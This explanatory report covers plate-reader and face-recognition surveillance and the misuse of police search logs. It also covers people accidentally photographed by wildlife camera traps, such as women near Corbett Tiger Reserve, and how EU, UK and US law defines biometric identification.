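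The complaint calls this 197 days of surveillance, which is an overstatement. If each of the five searches returned 30 days of records, they would cover at most 150 of those days, and fewer if any overlapped. The logs are good evidence that somebody looked for his car, but they do not show why, and "37" is a poor explanation. Murkerson infers the motive from the timing and from patrol cars he says he saw near his home and business. The deputies may have had another reason that they failed to write down.

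The Institute for Justice also lists three unnamed employees of the same sheriff's office who resigned in August 2026 during an audit of how they had used Flock. It does not connect them to Murkerson.

### Stops for a suspicious route

Movement records also let police start with a travel pattern and look for drivers who fit it. *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for 'Suspicious' Behavior* (Gil, 2026) retells the ACLU's account of a road trip by Grace Knowles, a Virginia woman in her twenties. She had driven through Oregon, Texas and Louisiana in September 2025 when an officer stopped her for staying too long in the left lane. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. He eventually said he was with the FBI, working on human and drug trafficking, and that the system had flagged her travel pattern. He showed her a map of the country on his computer, with circles where cameras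 had recorded her plate.

Other cases are similar. Police targeted one man for a traffic stop after he drove repeatedly between Wisconsin and Michigan, which local officers described as a known source of marijuana. Border officers asked a grandmother in California how often she visited casinos. In Texas, a man drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, spent one night there and drove home. He sued after a stop that followed the trip, and a federal jury sided with him in October 2026.

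Innocent people often make such trips. Smugglers on a highway, like guns in a school, are so rare that even a good pattern will mostly flag innocent drivers.

Alaniz's hunch about Kyle was correct, and officers can point to other seizures like it. But known cases are a poor guide to how often such hunches are right, because a stop that ends with 91 pounds of methamphetamine goes to court, while most stops that end with a warning about the left lane leave no public record. The officer also needs a traffic offence as a pretext, which is easy to find if he follows a car for long enough.

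### Text messages to car owners in Iran

Iran has used road cameras to enforce its rule that women must cover their hair. In July 2023, Amnesty International reported a police spokesman's figures for the two months from mid-April. Police had sent almost a million text messages warning women recorded unveiled in cars, and another 133,174 ordering people to stop using their vehicles for a set time. They had also confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

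In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission described a later version, in which police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a woman by entering the car's plate number, the place and the time. The system then sent the registered owner a text message threatening that police would impound the car. In September 2024, the app's operators extended it to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

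Officials have spoken of "smart" cameras, but it isn't publicly known how much of the work is automated. The car is identified as it would be for an ordinary speeding fine, by reading the plate and looking it up in a register. As with speeding fines, a weakness is that the message goes to the car's owner, who may be the woman's father or a taxi firm. A country that installs such a system to enforce its traffic laws already has most of what it would need for this kind of enforcement. Elsewhere, the law and the people who apply it protect drivers, but both can change faster than the cameras.

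### Cameras open to strangers

Outsiders can also gain access to the footage. Bloomberg reported in March 2021 that hackers had found an administrator's login for Verkada, an American camera company, and used it to access about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, schools and jails.

Some cameras have exposed their data online without being hacked. WIRED reported in January 2025 that more than 150 of Motorola's plate readers had been sending video and vehicle data to the open internet. One of them, in Nashville, recorded nearly 1,000 vehicles in 20 minutes. Motorola blamed changes that customers had made to their networks. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that anyone could watch at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which zoom in on people as well as cars, and download a month of old video without a password.

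A leaked movement record stays useful for as long as the person it describes keeps the same home, job and place of worship, which are all harder to change than a password.

Public records laws can also expose people's movements. According to Fox News, a Washington State judge ruled in 2025 that Flock images from two towns were public records under the law at the time, even though the company stored them. The case began when a resident asked for one hour of pictures. Such requests help people find out what the police are collecting, but they could also help a violent husband find out where his wife's car was.

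### Does being watched change what people do?

Critics also fear that cameras will discourage people from doing lawful things, such as going to a protest, a mosque or a clinic. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the people who stayed away.

Some of the best evidence that surveillance discourages lawful behaviour comes from the internet. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much the American government monitored online. Visits dropped at once and then kept falling. People seem to have avoided legal, harmless reading for fear of how it might look. But public interest in terrorism also changes for other reasons, and surveillance may not affect driving to a meeting in the same way as looking up an article.

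Evidence about cameras is self-reported. In a 2019 survey of more than 1,000 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 percent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition, though people often do not act on such answers. About half of all respondents said the technology would make them feel safer, so it might also encourage some people to go out. In interviews for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2024), activists, journalists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe described censoring themselves and avoiding certain people. The authorities in both countries have a record of mistreating opponents, so it is difficult to separate fear of the cameras from fear of the police.

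Murkerson's complaint contains a small example from the United States. He says he stopped working on a neighbouring police department's vehicles after six years because he no longer felt safe doing it. If his account is accurate, he lost a customer because he was being watched.

A better study would count visitors to clinics, mosques or union offices before and after plate readers were installed nearby, and compare the change with that at similar places without them. It would also need to check whether drivers knew about the plate readers, since those who didn't would have no reason to stay away. Until someone does such a study, the claim that plate readers deter lawful behaviour remains reasonable but largely untested.

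### What a search log can catch

Flock and many police departments respond to worries about misuse by saying that the system logs who made each search, when and for what stated reason, so officers who abuse it can expect to be caught.

Audits of search logs have exposed misuse by officers in Habersham County, Georgia, and Lee County, Alabama, among other places. Most of what the public knows about immigration searches also comes from such logs. Police who follow someone in an unmarked car leave much less of a record.

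But a log is useful only if somebody reads it. The Institute for Justice found that the police in Norfolk made 230,000 searches in two years, or about 315 a day. At one minute each, checking them all would take more than five hours every day. Suppose a supervisor checks a random 1 percent instead:

| Improper searches by one officer | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
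| 165 | 81% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

An officer in Deer Park, Texas, allegedly searched for one plate 165 times, while Murkerson's case involved five searches. Sampling would therefore probably expose an obsessed former partner, but not an officer who looks someone up a few times. Software that flags repeated searches for one plate would miss that officer too.

The supervisor also has to recognise an improper search. In Norfolk, the three most common search reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of all searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Police in Medford, Oregon, gave the reason "hehehe" 20 times. Someone at a sheriff's office in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras with the reason "LMAO". In Oklahoma City, documents that a resident obtained suggest there was almost no oversight of who could use Flock and why, according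 to Oklahoma City Free Press' *Docs show privacy, oversight concerns for camera system used by OKCPD*.

Outsiders found many of the known cases. A reporter's question led to the Louisiana deputy's dismissal, and Murkerson relied on a volunteer website. At least 84 of the 197 incidents in an earlier version of the Institute for Justice's database date from July to September 2026, though some of the misuse behind them had gone on for months or years. The most likely explanation is that many departments began to read their logs closely only after newspapers took an interest.

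TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate against* (2026) reports that Flock has promised mandatory case codes and automatic detection of misuse by the end of 2026. Codes would prevent officers from entering "hehehe" as the reason for a search and make it possible to compare a search with a case file. They would not have stopped Alaniz, because his stated reasons looked normal. Showing that "traffic violation" was untrue when he typed it required comparing the time of the search with what had happened on the road, which took the work of lawyers in a criminal trial.

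## People recorded by wildlife cameras

Cameras that researchers and rangers set up to photograph tigers, deer or elephants also photograph people who use the same paths. The software seldom identifies these people by name, but where neighbours know each other, a picture can be enough to identify someone.

### From a trigger to an alert

A camera trap is a camera, usually strapped to a tree, that takes pictures when something warm moves in front of it. Moving leaves and sunlight also set it off, so many of the pictures are empty. MegaDetector, a free model, sorts the pictures by detecting animals, people and vehicles, and a picture with none of these counts as empty. A second model, the species classifier, then identifies each animal.

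Many projects still collect memory cards after weeks or months and process the pictures in batches. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, a program that processes pictures as they arrive over the mobile network. In bench tests, it emailed an alert about six seconds after an upload finished. Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use it.

The MegaDetector user guide explains that for many projects, pictures of people and vehicles are "noise", or at least need separate handling. Software can use the detector's person label to set those pictures aside, blur them or delete them, but it can also use the label to trigger an alert. In Trap Tracker RT, users list the labels they want alerts for, each with a minimum confidence that defaults to 0.50. If they add "person" to a list that contained only "elephant", the program starts to report people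 without a new camera or model.

Take a picture of a woman collecting firewood:

| What the project does with the label "person" | What happens to her picture |
|---|---|
| Deletes it | Nobody sees it |
| Ignores it | It stays in the archive, where somebody may find it later |
| Sends an alert | A ranger receives it within seconds or minutes |

Lowering a camera's detection threshold can also make it report things other than its target. In *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*, Dertien, Negi and colleagues (2023) tested TrailGuard AI, a camera with a built-in detector, in India. When they set a very low probability threshold for animals, the tiger detector also reported leopards and sloth bears.

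Some of these systems now watch farms. A conservation group in Wales uses Trap Tracker RT with about 60 cameras to monitor farm gates as well as the nests of curlews, a wading bird. *The Case for AI-Enabled Gate Monitoring as Farm Security in the UK* (2026) reviewed the evidence for using such cameras against rural crime and found no study that had evaluated one at a farm gate.

### Human bycatch

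Incidental capture happens when a camera meant for animals unintentionally records a person. Researchers call it "human bycatch", after the unwanted catch in a fishing net. Intended surveillance, by contrast, uses a camera set up to record people. The two can produce identical pictures, and an accidental picture can later be put to a secondary use, such as evidence against the person in it.

For Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), in *Human Bycatch*, incidental capture turned out to be the normal case. In 2017 they sent a survey to more than 900 authors of camera-trap studies. About a quarter replied, describing 235 projects in 65 countries:

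| Answer about the most recent project | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The cameras photographed people at least once | 90.1% |
| The project set out to photograph people | 8.1% |
| At least one picture in ten showed people | 22.9% |
| The cameras recorded something the respondent judged illegal | 50.7% |
| The cameras recorded something private | 34.1% |
| The project made use of pictures of illegal activity | 44.3% |
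| The project had a plan for pictures of people | 26.6% |
| Somebody interfered with a camera | 76.1% |

More than five times as many projects used pictures of people apparently breaking the law as had set out to photograph people. In a later paper, *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*, Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that more than half of the researchers who had such pictures gave them to the authorities.

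The survey may exaggerate the problem if researchers who had trouble with people were more likely to reply. It may also understate the problem, because it left out rangers and charities that don't publish research, and they have more reason to photograph people on purpose. "Illegal" is the respondents' own word, and the survey did not establish how they decided who was breaking the law.

Two-thirds of respondents thought people had interfered with cameras because they feared what might happen to the pictures, and more than half thought people wanted to sell or reuse the equipment. These are guesses about other people's motives, but nearly a quarter of projects had a camera that somebody had blocked or covered, which a thief would have little reason to do. One woman complained because she thought the researchers were photographing children so they could steal the children later.

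### Women in the forest around Corbett

The survey covered only people who set up cameras, not those the cameras recorded. Trishant Simlai, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, spent 14 months in 2018 and 2019 around the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, where he interviewed 270 people, including many women from nearby villages. He published the results with Sandbrook and others in November 2024 as *The Gendered Forest*.

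The women go into the forest for firewood, grass and herbs. According to Mongabay (2024), they may gather forest products in some areas at its edge. Many also go to get away from the men in their villages, where domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread, according to the University of Cambridge. They sing while they work, which helps keep elephants and tigers away. Near a camera they talk and sing more quietly, because they don't know who is watching or listening.

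Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) reports that some women now walk farther into the forest to avoid the cameras. One of them told Simlai in 2019 that fear of the cameras was forcing her into "unfamiliar spaces". A tiger killed her in 2024. Her death fits Simlai's account, but one case can't show that cameras increase the danger.

In 2017 a camera trap accidentally photographed an autistic woman from a marginalised caste while she was relieving herself. Young men working temporarily for the forest authorities shared the picture in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups to shame her. Villagers, who recognised her without face recognition software, then smashed and burned every camera they could find.

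Rangers also flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest, although the women had a legal right to collect there. Some women dropped their firewood and ran for cover. A ranger told the researchers that his colleagues had reported a couple to the police after a camera recorded them in a moment of "romance".

At least one woman ran in front of a wildlife camera when her husband beat her, because he would not follow her there.

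Simlai told Mongabay India (2025) that some headlines had sensationalised his work by suggesting that the state had ordered spying on villagers. He had not used the word "spy". In its statement, his university did accuse local government and male villagers of deliberately misusing the technology, but it did not allege an official order. Simlai says the forest department tried to discredit him and alleged that he had broken the terms of his research permission. He replies that the permission covered a separate study of forest staff, and that he needed none to interview people in villages outside the reserve.

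### Poachers, tigers and elephants

From September to December 2022, Dertien and colleagues ran seven hidden TrailGuard cameras in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, also in northern India. On two nights, one camera photographed the same group of people carrying a gun and knives, the second time with a dead deer. The pictures arrived while the group was still in the forest or had just left, and the authorities quickly identified the people. When the study was published, investigators were still trying to locate them.

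The researchers also report that alerts helped rangers catch several groups of poachers in Serengeti National Park and elsewhere in East Africa. Their source is a 2018 article that one of them wrote for Intel, which made the camera's chips. Fergus mentions prosecutions in Uganda and Britain after cameras recorded poaching, but the case reports are secret for security reasons. Such cameras plausibly catch poachers, but Dertien and colleagues leave the question of whether they reduce poaching to future research.

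Cameras can also warn villagers about dangerous animals, and people who dislike being photographed may still want those warnings. In central India, 12 TrailGuard cameras detected tigers 61 times in two months, and officials usually had the picture within 30 to 42 seconds. The officials told village leaders about the detections they found most worrying, but not quickly. The trial was too small to show any effect on attacks or livestock losses. Villagers at a workshop there were optimistic about the cameras, and their leader asked whether the cameras could also warn of leopards.

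In Kenya, a project called PARC has used Trap Tracker RT since September 2026 to reduce conflict between people and elephants. When one of its three cameras detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared community well. This does not require pictures of people. The system's weak point is that it misses animals. In Fergus's test on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, all of which contained an animal, the model that PARC uses found none in about a quarter of them. A newer two-stage model missed the animal in only 1.6 percent.

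Remote cameras may also protect rangers, because staff who know where armed hunters are can avoid them. Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues cite research supporting this, but also early evidence that carrying tracking devices can distress staff and even expose them to more risk.

### Firewood and poaching

MegaDetector can detect a person on a path, but it has no label for poachers, so someone has to decide what that person is doing there. The cameras in central India that warned of tigers near one village also sent daily pictures of villagers grazing cattle or collecting forest products.

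Suppose 20 villagers walk past a camera every day, and a group of poachers passes once a month. In 30 days the camera sends 600 alerts about villagers and one about poachers. All 601 are correct detections of people, so raising the detection threshold would not help distinguish poachers from villagers. Rangers who treated every alert as a sign of poachers would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

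A project could limit alerts to the night, or to areas where nobody may gather anything. Either limit would prevent alerts about many of the villagers, but a night limit would also miss any poachers who come by day. With an area limit, the Corbett women who go deeper into the forest to avoid cameras might end up where a person sets off an alert.

People who sort the pictures by hand can make the same mistake. *Human Bycatch*, by Sandbrook and colleagues, describes a study from Sumatra in which the category "illegal human presence" included both armed poachers and people collecting forest products. That may have been right under the park's rules, but around Corbett the same label would make a woman with a legal right to gather wood a suspect.

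Fear of this confusion is one reason people damage cameras. Wildlife researchers often assume that someone who breaks a camera is destroying evidence of a crime, according to Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *Negotiating The Gaze*, an article Simlai wrote during his fieldwork. A study in Nepal found that villagers did not know what the cameras were for or how the authorities would treat pictures of people collecting firewood and fodder. Sound recorders raise similar worries. In *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent*, a villager asked whether someone who gathered forest products while servicing a recorder would get into trouble with the guards.

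### Codes of practice

Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues propose seven principles for conservationists who use cameras, drones and similar tools:

1. Recognise that the technology can affect people.
2. Use it only where it is necessary and proportionate to the problem.
3. Assess its possible effects on everyone, including staff.
4. Involve the people it may record, and seek their consent.
5. Be open and accountable about its use.
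6. Respect people's rights and vulnerabilities.
7. Protect the data.

The more specific advice is that projects should put up signs where people enter the area and mark each camera with a name and contact details. Conservationists outside government should not routinely give the government data about people unless there is a legitimate prior agreement, a warrant, or an emergency such as an imminent threat to life.

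These rules are hard to apply to anti-poaching cameras, because a marked camera is easy to avoid or steal. Where poaching is the main threat, Dertien and colleagues recommend hiding cameras and keeping their locations from villagers. Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues accept that law enforcement may sometimes need to watch people without their knowledge, provided someone has first established that this is legal and legitimate. The signs they recommend need not give exact locations, so a project can tell people that the forest has cameras without revealing where they are.

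Consent is also difficult because a village meeting can approve a camera without hearing from women, whom it will photograph most. In northern India, women do most of the gathering and so encounter the cameras more often, but few attend most village consultations about conservation. At the workshop in central India, men asked most of the questions.

*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) adapts the seven principles to AI. It notes that data is hard to remove from a model after training, a problem that ordinary cameras do not have. If developers have already trained a model on a woman's photograph, deleting the photograph from the archive may not remove its data from the model.

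Simlai says that in India even the lowest-ranking forest staff can see camera-trap data, and that no regulations govern its use. He wants binding rules rather than a ban because he considers the cameras crucial for conservation.

### Deleting people from the pictures

Software can delete or blur people before anyone sees them, but where it does this matters. Conservation AI, an earlier system from Fergus's group, sent every picture to servers in Britain, including pictures of people in Kenya and Uganda. It then blurred or removed people and number plates, depending on the partner organisation. Trap Tracker RT can keep everything on a computer that the local organisation owns. This keeps people's pictures from being sent abroad, but it would not have helped the woman at Corbett, whose picture local workers shared.

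Filtering pictures before a wildlife camera sends them is not enough to protect the people it records. TrailGuard doesn't transmit false triggers, but it saves them on its memory card, so whoever collects the card can still see any people in those pictures. Deleting pictures of people inside the camera would protect them better, but only if the detector detected the people.

Detectors also miss people. Fennell and colleagues (2022), in *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification*, tested MegaDetector on pictures from a study of outdoor recreation in British Columbia, Canada. At a confidence threshold of 90 percent, it found 95 percent of the pictures that showed people, and 99 percent of the pictures it labelled as showing people did show them. If a project deleted only the pictures with that label, 500 of every 10,000 pictures of people would stay in the archive.

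The chance of leaving some trace of a visit is higher, because many cameras take several pictures per trigger. With five pictures and independent errors, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

As with repeated plate readings, errors within a burst of pictures are probably related. If so, fewer visits would leave any pictures than if the errors were independent, but those that did would leave more of them.

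A lower threshold would delete more pictures of people, but also some of animals. The Ontario government measured a similar trade-off when it used MegaDetector to remove empty pictures. *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©* (Martin and DeWitt, 2025) reports that a very cautious threshold discarded 38 percent of 193,226 pictures and lost 1.4 percent of those that showed an animal, person or vehicle. Also keeping pictures taken within 15 minutes of a likely sighting made it possible to use a higher threshold, which discarded 83 percent of all pictures and lost only 0.8 percent of the non-empty ones.

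To remove people from its images, a project could reverse this method and delete every picture taken within about a minute of a detected person. That would remove many of the pictures of people that the detector missed, but it would also delete pictures of animals, such as a deer that followed a hiker down the path.

The Ontario figures do not show how often the detector misses people, because they combine animals, people and vehicles, and only about 2 percent of the detections were people. They also count it as a success when the detector labels a person as an animal. If the detector is used to delete pictures of people, that is a failure, because the picture stays in the archive.

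MegaDetector's developers have released newer versions since Fennell's test, and these may find more people. But the developers warn that version 5 produces a very different range of confidence values from version 4, so a threshold that removed most images of people before an update may leave many more of them in the archive if a project keeps it afterwards.

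## Which steps the law treats as recognition

In most countries, few special rules apply to software that detects a person in a picture, but using software to identify that person may require a judge's permission or be illegal. Legislators usually wrote these rules for one technology at a time, such as face recognition or plate readers. Adding or switching on one component of a combined surveillance system can therefore bring it under a different law, even though the camera and its pictures stay the same.

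### How the EU defines identification

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, has some of the most detailed definitions. In shortened form, they are:

| Term | Meaning in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Biometric data | Personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics |
| Biometric identification | Automatically establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with that of people in a database |
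| Biometric verification | A one-to-one comparison with biometric data that the person provided earlier |
| Remote biometric identification system | An AI system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, using a reference database |
| Real-time | Capture, comparison and identification all happen without a significant delay |

The face module in City Sentinel, the Pakistani prototype, would be a remote biometric identification system because it compares passers-by with enrolled people, and the passers-by do nothing to take part. The weapon detector in the same program would not qualify, because it does not establish anyone's identity.

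Until the operator enrolls someone by uploading a photograph, the face module converts each face into 512 numbers but cannot identify anyone, because it has nothing to compare the numbers with. But the Act's definition depends on the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that the module met that definition from the day it was installed.

The Act exempts verification from its high-risk rules if the system's sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport qualifies. If the gate also checks each traveller against a list of wanted people, it no longer has that sole purpose, even if the software is the same.

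### The ban on live searches by police

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
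- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not speeding or ordinary theft.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Even then, they may search only for specific individuals. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start the search without permission if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

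Much of what London's police do with live face recognition would be hard to fit into these exceptions. For example, checking whether registered sex offenders are obeying court orders is not one of the three purposes.

The ban covers only law enforcement, including work that others do on behalf of the police. It does not apply to a supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters for its own purposes. The supermarket must still comply with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

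### Searches after the event

The AI Act allows police to use software to search recorded pictures for a face, but classes that software as high-risk. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. Each search must be necessary for investigating a specific offence, and police may not base a decision that harms someone legally only on the software's output.

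Police do not need this authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably cover a search like the one that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, where police had a picture of an unknown man and wanted to identify him.

Another rule requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement if legislators consider it disproportionate.

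These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make some older systems comply. The postponement does not cover the ban on live searches, so for now the AI Act restricts live searches much more than searches of recordings. Police searches of recordings still come under a 2016 EU directive, which allows police to use biometric data for identification only when it is strictly necessary and the law authorises it.

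The boundary between live and recorded searches is inexact. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few moments, but it sets no maximum delay. Searching a day's recordings overnight is probably an after-the-event search, but a search after a ten-minute delay is harder to classify.

### Plates, jackets and body shape

A number plate is not a human characteristic, so plate reading is not biometric identification under the AI Act, even if a register lookup then supplies the keeper's name. Data protection law still applies, because a plate that the operator can trace to someone is personal data.

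National courts can impose stricter limits. In December 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that an automatic plate check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate police compare with a hotlist, even if there is no match and the system deletes the plate at once. In 2008, the court had ruled that checks with no match and immediate deletion did not interfere with drivers' rights. German police therefore need a sufficient legal basis to compare plates, not only to act on a match.

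A search for a red jacket also falls outside the definition of biometric data, because a jacket is not a characteristic of the person wearing it. France made a similar distinction in a 2023 law for the Paris Olympics, which let police test software that detected events such as abandoned bags, weapons and fires but prohibited face recognition, other biometric identification and automatic links to other personal data.

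Re-identification is harder to classify. The AI Act's preamble mentions body shape, gait and posture as examples of human features that a system might recognise. A typical re-identification network turns a picture of the whole person into one list of numbers, which may reflect both the clothes and the body. Even the designers may not know how much each contributes. They could test this by filming the same people in different clothes. If the network still links the pictures, it must be using something other than the clothes.

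The Act does not define identity, so it is also unclear whether linking two sightings of an unnamed person "establishes their identity". It could, if the stored pictures from the previous camera count as a reference database. If identity means a name or an existing record, the chain counts as recognition only when someone connects the sightings to one.

Searching for drivers with suspicious travel patterns, as Flock's newer tool does, could fall under a different rule. The AI Act classes software that police use to profile people in criminal investigations as high-risk, even if it uses no biometric data.

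### The Bridges ruling and its successor

The AI Act does not apply to police in Britain, and Parliament has not passed a law specifically on face recognition. The rules come from data protection, equality and human rights law, court rulings and police guidance. The Home Office admits in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that someone in Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police documents to fully understand the basis for the cameras on their high street.

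The leading case is *Bridges*. Edward Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after the force used live face recognition near him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020 on three grounds:

- The rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
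- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court did not find live face recognition unlawful in itself. It also rejected Bridges's argument that using it on those two occasions had been disproportionate.

The High Court had earlier held that the system processes biometric data about everyone whose face it converts into numbers, including people who match nobody and whose data it deletes immediately. So under British law, the stricter duties begin when the software computes the embedding, before it makes any comparison. For British police, computing the embedding is "sensitive processing", which generally has to be strictly necessary.

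In 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the policy of London's Metropolitan Police by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to the force, the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained "clear, precise and effective safeguards". This summary comes from the winning side and omits most of the reasoning, but the result is consistent with *Bridges*, in which the court objected to the lack of clear limits rather than to the technology.

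The judgment concerned one force's policy, but ten forces in England and Wales had used live face recognition by December 2025. A force with looser rules on watchlists and locations could still lose in court.

### Hats, bags and vehicles

The Home Office consultation, which opened on December 4, 2025, asked which technologies a new law should cover and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Home Office examples | Operations it could include |
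|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Faces, fingerprints, DNA | Person recognition by face, voice or gait |
| Inferential | A person who has collapsed, or is pacing at a known suicide spot | Inference about behaviour |
| Object recognition | Hats, bags, vehicles | Description searches, and possibly plate reading |

In Question 3 of its consultation, the Home Office asked whether the law should apply to software that can identify people's clothing, their belongings or things they use, such as a vehicle. Its example is a search through hundreds of hours of video to find the route of a wanted man who wore a particular jacket. The Home Office calls this object recognition, although the purpose of the search is to follow one person from camera to camera.

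*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a response by the British civil rights group Liberty, calls for the law to cover objects and vehicles too. The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) wants the law's scope to depend on what police use a tool for, and would include tools that classify or monitor people as well as those that identify them. Its wording would cover a search for a red jacket even if no one learned the wearer's name.

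The government replied on November 4, 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". The introduction also mentions "overt surveillance technologies", which is broad enough to include plate readers, but does not name vehicles or clothing. Neither does the Home Office's announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). How much of the rest of the chain the law covers will depend on how the bill defines "similar technologies".

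The plans are clearer about who will have to follow the law. The consultation had proposed covering only law enforcement organisations and the law enforcement work of other public bodies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would now also apply to some safeguarding work by public bodies in England and Wales. Shops and other businesses that use face recognition against crime would get a separate code.

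The planned law would require police use of face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers could use it only where they believe wanted people might be present. Police technologies would also need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

A new independent body would check whether forces comply. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that when the Home Office first proposed such a body, it said the body would build on the roles of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

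All this depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government announced in the 2026 King's Speech, the annual outline of its planned laws. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes the promise that the bill will make clear "when use of these technologies can be justified". Ministers had not put the bill before Parliament by November 17, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, published *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards would be in the act itself rather than in a code of practice.

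Webster considers it essential that Parliament can add other technologies to the framework later, which would matter for behavioural analysis. Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* reproduces an exchange in which a member of the House of Lords asked whether the legislation would support behavioural analysis. The minister did not answer the question, replying that the framework would cover "all aspects of facial recognition technology".

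In Britain, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 explicitly includes plate readers in its definition of surveillance camera systems. Police and local councils in England and Wales must have regard to a code of practice for such systems. The code covers both plate reading and face recognition, though data protection law sets stricter conditions for face recognition.

### Faces and plates in American law

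The United States has no general federal law limiting police use of face recognition or plate readers. Apart from the constitutional rulings on movement records, the rules vary by state and city, and most cover either faces or plates but not both.

Since 2019, a single San Francisco ordinance has generally banned city departments from using face recognition but allowed them to use plate readers if the city's elected board approves a policy for the readers. The city's police can therefore run hundreds of plate readers but not a face watchlist.

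Virginia has separate laws for the two technologies:

| | Faces, 2022 law | Plates, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit on use | Police may not track an identified person in public in real time | Only for listed purposes, such as criminal investigations, missing people and stolen vehicles |
| Accuracy | The algorithm must score at least 98 percent in a NIST test | No comparable minimum |
| What an alert or match can justify | A match cannot support probable cause in a warrant application | Officers must confirm the plate or vehicle, or have independent grounds, before a stop |
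| Storage | No building a database from live video | Deletion after 21 days in most cases |

A law like Virginia's would have barred the Florida investigator from using the 93 percent match to support a warrant for Dillon, but not from using it to put him in a photo lineup. The rule for plates would catch many misreads but few wrong hotlist entries.

Many states don't limit how long police can keep plate readings. But New Hampshire requires police to delete a reading within three minutes unless it produces an alert, which prevents them from building up movement records.

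American laws on face scans also differ in whom they cover. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they scan the geometry of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't. The act exempts state and local government. A private car park in Chicago would therefore need consent to match drivers' faces, but the act would not require the city's police to get it.

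Washington State's law is unusually clear about re-identification. Government agencies generally need a warrant to use face recognition for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or "persistent tracking", which means following someone by their face without identifying them. Tracking becomes persistent if the agency keeps the face template for more than 48 hours or links the data to other information that makes the person identifiable. Suppose a camera network follows an unnamed woman across a town centre. The tracking is not persistent if the network deletes her template that evening, but it becomes persistent as soon as the network links her to a plate in the car park, because the plate can lead to her name.

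The definition covers only software that analyses facial features, so following the same woman by her coat or car would not count. Flock advertises description searches "without facial recognition", which may reassure customers but also means that many face recognition laws do not cover these searches.

Police can sometimes exceed what the law allows just by turning on alerts. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use face recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that a private network of more than 200 cameras had sent officers live alerts for two years when it recognised people on a watchlist. Police had paused the alerts that April while they reviewed whether the arrangement complied with the ordinance.

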